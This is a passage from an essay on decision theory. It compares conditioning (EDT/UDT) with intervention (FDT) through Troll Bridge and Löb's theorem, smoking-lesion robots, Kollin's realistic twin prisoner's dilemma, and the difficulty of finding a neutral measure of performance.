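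1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of what PA proves. If crossing had positive probability, its expected utility given crossing would be −10, and it would have preferred the stream.
4. So crossing had probability zero, and the agent crossed because of the chicken rule.
5. So the troll blew up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
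6. PA can follow steps 2 to 5. It therefore proves that if it has a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent therefore takes the stream. The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter, since the argument would also work if the explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only 0.000001. The agent gives the explosion a probability of 1, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain.

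Intervention gives a different answer if the graph puts the troll's condition upstream of the agent's choice. Let r be the probability that the condition holds. Setting the output to "cross" leaves r unchanged, so crossing is worth

10(1 − r) − 10r = 10 − 20r,

which is 9.8 if r is 0.01. The agent crosses whenever r is below one half.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people smoke and causes cancer. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that crossing is best, so it would make the agent cross and also set off the troll. In both cases the agent avoids a harmless act because it would be a sign of a hidden fault. The tickle defence doesn't help with Troll Bridge, because the agent has no equivalent of a craving that would reveal whether its logic is consistent. Also, once the agent is certain that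 crossing leads to −10, no other evidence about itself can make crossing look better.

### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

Several readers of Demski's post defended the agent. They argued that anyone who knows its code and sees it start to cross should infer that its reasoning has failed and expect an explosion. One reader agreed that an observer should reason this way, but said the agent itself should consider only the causal effects of crossing while it is still deciding. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2009.

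Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She rejects the move because she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest. In the discussion, Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to infer future mistakes from a move that looks bad. But he thought the reasoning was circular when the player expects mistakes only because the move is bad, and the move is bad only because of those mistakes. He found this objection more convincing against the probabilistic agent than against the agent that needs proofs, since the probabilistic agent could have crossed as a calculated risk.

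Another objection was that the first argument depends on an arbitrary detail of the code, since it fails if the agent crosses by default when it has no useful proof. Demski replied that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. This restores the argument, but the troll then punishes different behaviour in different agents.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. If the agent occasionally crosses at random to see what happens, the troll blows up the bridge then too, because randomness also counts as a dumb reason to cross. Demski says that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. He leaves out the details of this version, and another researcher has doubted that the argument works for such agents. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards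 without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

One reader proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. This matters for UDT because a fully updateless agent would choose by the probabilities it had before it found the proof. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.01 to PA being inconsistent, 1 to crossing if PA is inconsistent, and 0.5 to crossing if PA is consistent. Conditional on crossing, the probability of inconsistency is then 0.01/0.505, or about 2%. The expected value of crossing is about 9.6, so the agent crosses even though it uses conditioning.

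So Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that condition after learning the proof, and evidential UDT can avoid the problem by conditioning from an early enough distribution. Demski replied to the reader that this assumes a solution to logical updatelessness. The proof is short, so the agent would have to use a very early distribution, from before its other beliefs had become reliable. It would also have no way to correct a mistaken judgment that some line of thought was harmful.

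Intervention may not avoid the problem in general. Demski says that versions of FDT will "often" succeed, and the calculation above works because it already places the troll's condition upstream of the choice. Eisenstat's example was originally a counterexample to a way of defining logical counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs, so using counterfactuals isn't enough to escape it. Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what its acts lead to, and lets these expectations disagree with what it could prove. He says any solution seems to need something like this, because an agent whose expectations always respect what its logic implies will refuse to cross.

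Garrabrant is sympathetic to the idea that an ideal reasoner should follow updateless EDT on the algorithmic view, and that pretending to be an ideal reasoner can be catastrophic. Intervention is then a way to get approximately the right answer despite unreliable beliefs about oneself. Demski called the combination of these two ideas "Scott's Paradox" and thought it should disappear once there is a concept of rationality that works as sound advice for limited agents.

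### Robots that don't know what they like

A disagreement that depended on neither trolls nor Löb's theorem would be more convincing. Demski tried to construct one by repairing the smoking lesion problem. In his example, half of all robots love smoking and value it at 10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, and each loses 100. The part of a robot that forms beliefs has no access to its utility function, although the part that chooses does. A robot can therefore learn what it likes only from what it does, which blocks the tickle defence.

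Suppose every robot also smokes at random 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers otherwise never smoked, smoking would be no evidence of being one. Conditioning would then give −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so they would start to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would almost prove that a robot was a smoke-lover, so conditioning would give nearly −90 for smoking and almost 0 for abstaining. The two options are equal when smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Smoke-lovers that use intervention always smoke, because smoking adds 10 whatever the hunter does. They face the same danger as smoke-lovers that use conditioning, and they enjoy themselves more. Demski saw no way for updatelessness to help, since the robots have no earlier and more ignorant point of view from which to choose.

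However, a reply to Demski showed that one can turn the example against intervention by changing the payoffs. A smoke-lover now gets 10 if it smokes and the hunter then destroys it, −90 if it smokes and survives, and 0 if it abstains. The other robots never want to smoke. An intervening smoke-lover that gives each type a probability of one half expects

½ × 10 + ½ × (−90) = −40

from smoking, and abstains. A conditioning smoke-lover infers from smoking that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter will destroy it, so it expects 10 and smokes. It is right, since it really is a smoke-lover. Another participant thought that abstaining was still the sensible choice for a robot with no introspection.

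In both versions, the robot chooses using a utility function that its beliefs don't take into account. Demski admitted that this is a bad design and said he had no example without an obviously bad design. The robots are therefore weak evidence against conditioning, but they show that an agent with a serious gap in its self-knowledge can do badly using either method.

### A dilemma between near-twins

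The main case for conditioning concerns agents that are similar but not identical. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version from the FDT paper in which an agent and her twin reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice causally affects the other. With exact copies, conditioning and intervention both recommend cooperating, because one function determines both choices.

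Sylvester Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that FDT needs the two agents to compute exactly the same function. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably do so in different ways, which means they compute different functions. The ideal theory influences both approximations, but neither approximation influences the other. Setting the output of one agent's function therefore has no effect on the other agent, although learning that output would still be evidence about what the other will do.

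Suppose, for example, that the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, as far as the agent knows. Each agent follows the recommendation with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. If one agent cooperates, the ideal theory recommends cooperation with probability 0.9, so the other agent cooperates with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the first agent defects, the same calculation gives the other a probability of 0.18 of cooperating. Conditioning therefore gives

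cooperate: 0.82 × 1,000,000 = 820,000

defect: 0.18 × 1,001,000 + 0.82 × 1,000 = 181,000

and recommends cooperating. Intervention leaves the other agent's probability of cooperating at one half, so cooperating is worth 500,000 and defecting 501,000. Defecting would be better by $1,000 whatever that probability was.

Conditioning can recommend cooperation even if the agents approximate the ideal theory poorly. If each follows the ideal theory with probability a, the difference between the two conditional probabilities is (2a − 1)². Conditioning recommends cooperation when this difference exceeds 0.001, which happens once a is above about 51.6%. This case has the same structure as the version of counterfactual mugging where S and Omega's rule of thumb both depend on a third mathematical fact, which here is the ideal theory's recommendation.

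This result also depends on what the agent has already worked out. Suppose it learns that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. The other agent then cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the first one does, so conditioning gives 900,000 for cooperating and 901,000 for defecting. An evidential agent that updates on this mathematical fact defects. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation, meaning that the agent doesn't already know anything that makes its own act irrelevant as evidence. Evidential UDT can meet the requirement by using probabilities from before it learned the recommendation, just as it needed early probabilities to cross the troll's bridge.

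In the 2021 conversation, Demski similarly said that in Newcomb's problem, EDT will eventually learn to take both boxes if Omega predicts the agent no better than the agent predicts itself, because the agent's knowledge of its own act removes the correlation. To estimate how a person's vote correlates with other people's votes, he would ask how the correlation changes if she forgets some of what she knows. He said it usually increases a lot. But he called this method ad hoc, and asked which prior an updateless agent should use and how much information it should ignore.

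### Can intervention recover cooperation?

An FDT agent might think there is some chance that the other agent computes exactly the same function. Kollin considers this, but thinks the chance is too small because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. With the FDT paper's payoffs, however, even a very small chance is enough. If the functions are the same with probability s, cooperating is better than defecting by 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars, so an intervening agent cooperates once s is above 0.1%. With the more ordinary payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, s would have to be above 50%. Kollin's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary dilemmas than for the one in the FDT paper.

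Another possibility is that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in difficult ones. Kollin objects that the agents would have to draw the line between the two in exactly the same place. He treats each agent's function as a complete table of what it does in every situation, so any difference between the tables makes them different functions. But one can intervene on the output for a single problem without intervening on the whole table. Dai's 2009 account of logical consequences already included programs that agree with S on only some inputs. If both agents provably give the same answer to this problem, it isn't obvious why a difference on other problems should matter.

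A commenter on Kollin's post objected that he takes "some supposed rules of logical nodes a little too seriously". One adds logical nodes to a causal model to get a practical prediction of what happens when one decides. Different agents may choose different nodes, and the nodes don't have to correspond to the exact history of anybody's software. If the agent puts its node at the ideal theory's recommendation, an intervention influences both players. When each follows the recommendation with probability 0.9, the expected payoffs are

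set to cooperate: 0.81 × 1,000,000 + 0.09 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 900,100

set to defect: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.09 × 1,001,000 + 0.81 × 1,000 = 100,900

and the agent tries to cooperate.

Kollin considers a similar method and doubts that it is stable. An agent's own approximation produces its choice, not the ideal theory. If the agent expects its opponent to imagine itself as the ideal theory and therefore cooperate, the agent can gain $1,000 by defecting. The opponent can reason the same way, and then both defect.

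The commenter is right that a model of the world can leave out differences that don't matter. But someone still has to decide which differences matter, and if they decide by the strength of the correlation between the agents, then FDT needs the same judgement about evidence that conditioning does. If the agents merely share some distant mathematical influence, an interventionist presumably wants to keep their nodes separate. Kollin's example shows that FDT has no agreed rule for when two agents should share a node.

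Even exact copies can fail to cooperate if they play different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a later post, describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one a guard and the other an inmate. An FDT agent that chooses only its output for its own observations treats the output for the other role as fixed, so both twins defect. They would have preferred to commit in advance to cooperating in either role.

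A reply, *In the authors' preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies*, says that simpler versions of FDT and UDT both have this problem, and that both can solve it by having the agent set a node for its whole policy, upstream of every individual decision. The post's author agreed that this seems to work. With the payoffs above and an equal chance of either role, the policy of always cooperating is worth $1,000,000, defecting in just one role is worth $500,500 on average, and always defecting is worth $1,000. Choosing a whole policy restores cooperation between copies that share a policy, but it doesn't help Kollin's agents, because two different approximations needn't share one.

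Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kollin notes that agents with little computing power may approximate evidential UDT too poorly to take their correlation into account. The correlation between two AI systems may also be weak if developers start them from different principles and let them improve themselves. He concludes only that someone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with similar agents has a reason to prefer conditioning.

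### No neutral measure of performance

Comparing payoffs does not settle whether conditioning is better than intervening. Two conditioning near-twins who both cooperate get $1,000,000 each, while two intervening ones who both defect get $1,000 each. An interventionist can accept these figures and still deny that conditioning is better, because each cooperator would have made another $1,000 by defecting, given what her twin did. On the interventionist's view, the cooperator was lucky that her twin cooperated, and her own choice did not cause it. Comparing the average winnings of agents who cooperate with those of agents who defect means comparing conditional expectations, so the test assumes EDT's standard of success.

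Oesterheld argues more generally that there is no agreed way to tell which of two decision theories does better even in a single problem, and that finding one is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Schwarz raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" dilemma. A dilemma is fair in their sense if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in it. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the contents of the opaque box don't causally depend on the choice.

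In Troll Bridge, an agent that crosses safely gets 10 and one that takes the stream gets 0, which may make the case look like an exception. But these agents have different code. The conditioning agent can reply that an agent with *its* code would cross only if something had gone wrong, and the bridge would then explode. Whether the safe crossing counts against the conditioning agent depends on whether the two agents faced the same problem.

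In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to construct a problem case against any decision theory. One could take this to show that every theory does worse than some other theory in some case. One response is to define equivalence between decision problems in a way that invalidates the argument, but Skalse points out that this would also affect how we compare theories in familiar cases, including Newcomb's problem.

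A tournament between programs would give definite scores, but they would depend on how often its designer made each problem appear. Including many near-twins would favour conditioning, while including many trolls might favour intervention. We can still use payoffs to compare designs if we know which problems an agent will face and what outcomes its designers want. The comparison then depends on those designers' standard of success, and other designers may use a different one.

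A theory can also fail by its own standard, for example if an agent that follows it would prefer to become a different kind of agent. The theorems of Demski and colleagues on self-modification rule this out for UDT1 and UDT1.1 under certain assumptions. Earlier work studied agents that must prove their actions safe, for which Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, although Troll Bridge shows that Löb's theorem can still cause them trouble elsewhere. Self-endorsement is a useful test because it doesn't require a neutral standard, but for the same reason it can't show which of two theories is better if both pass.
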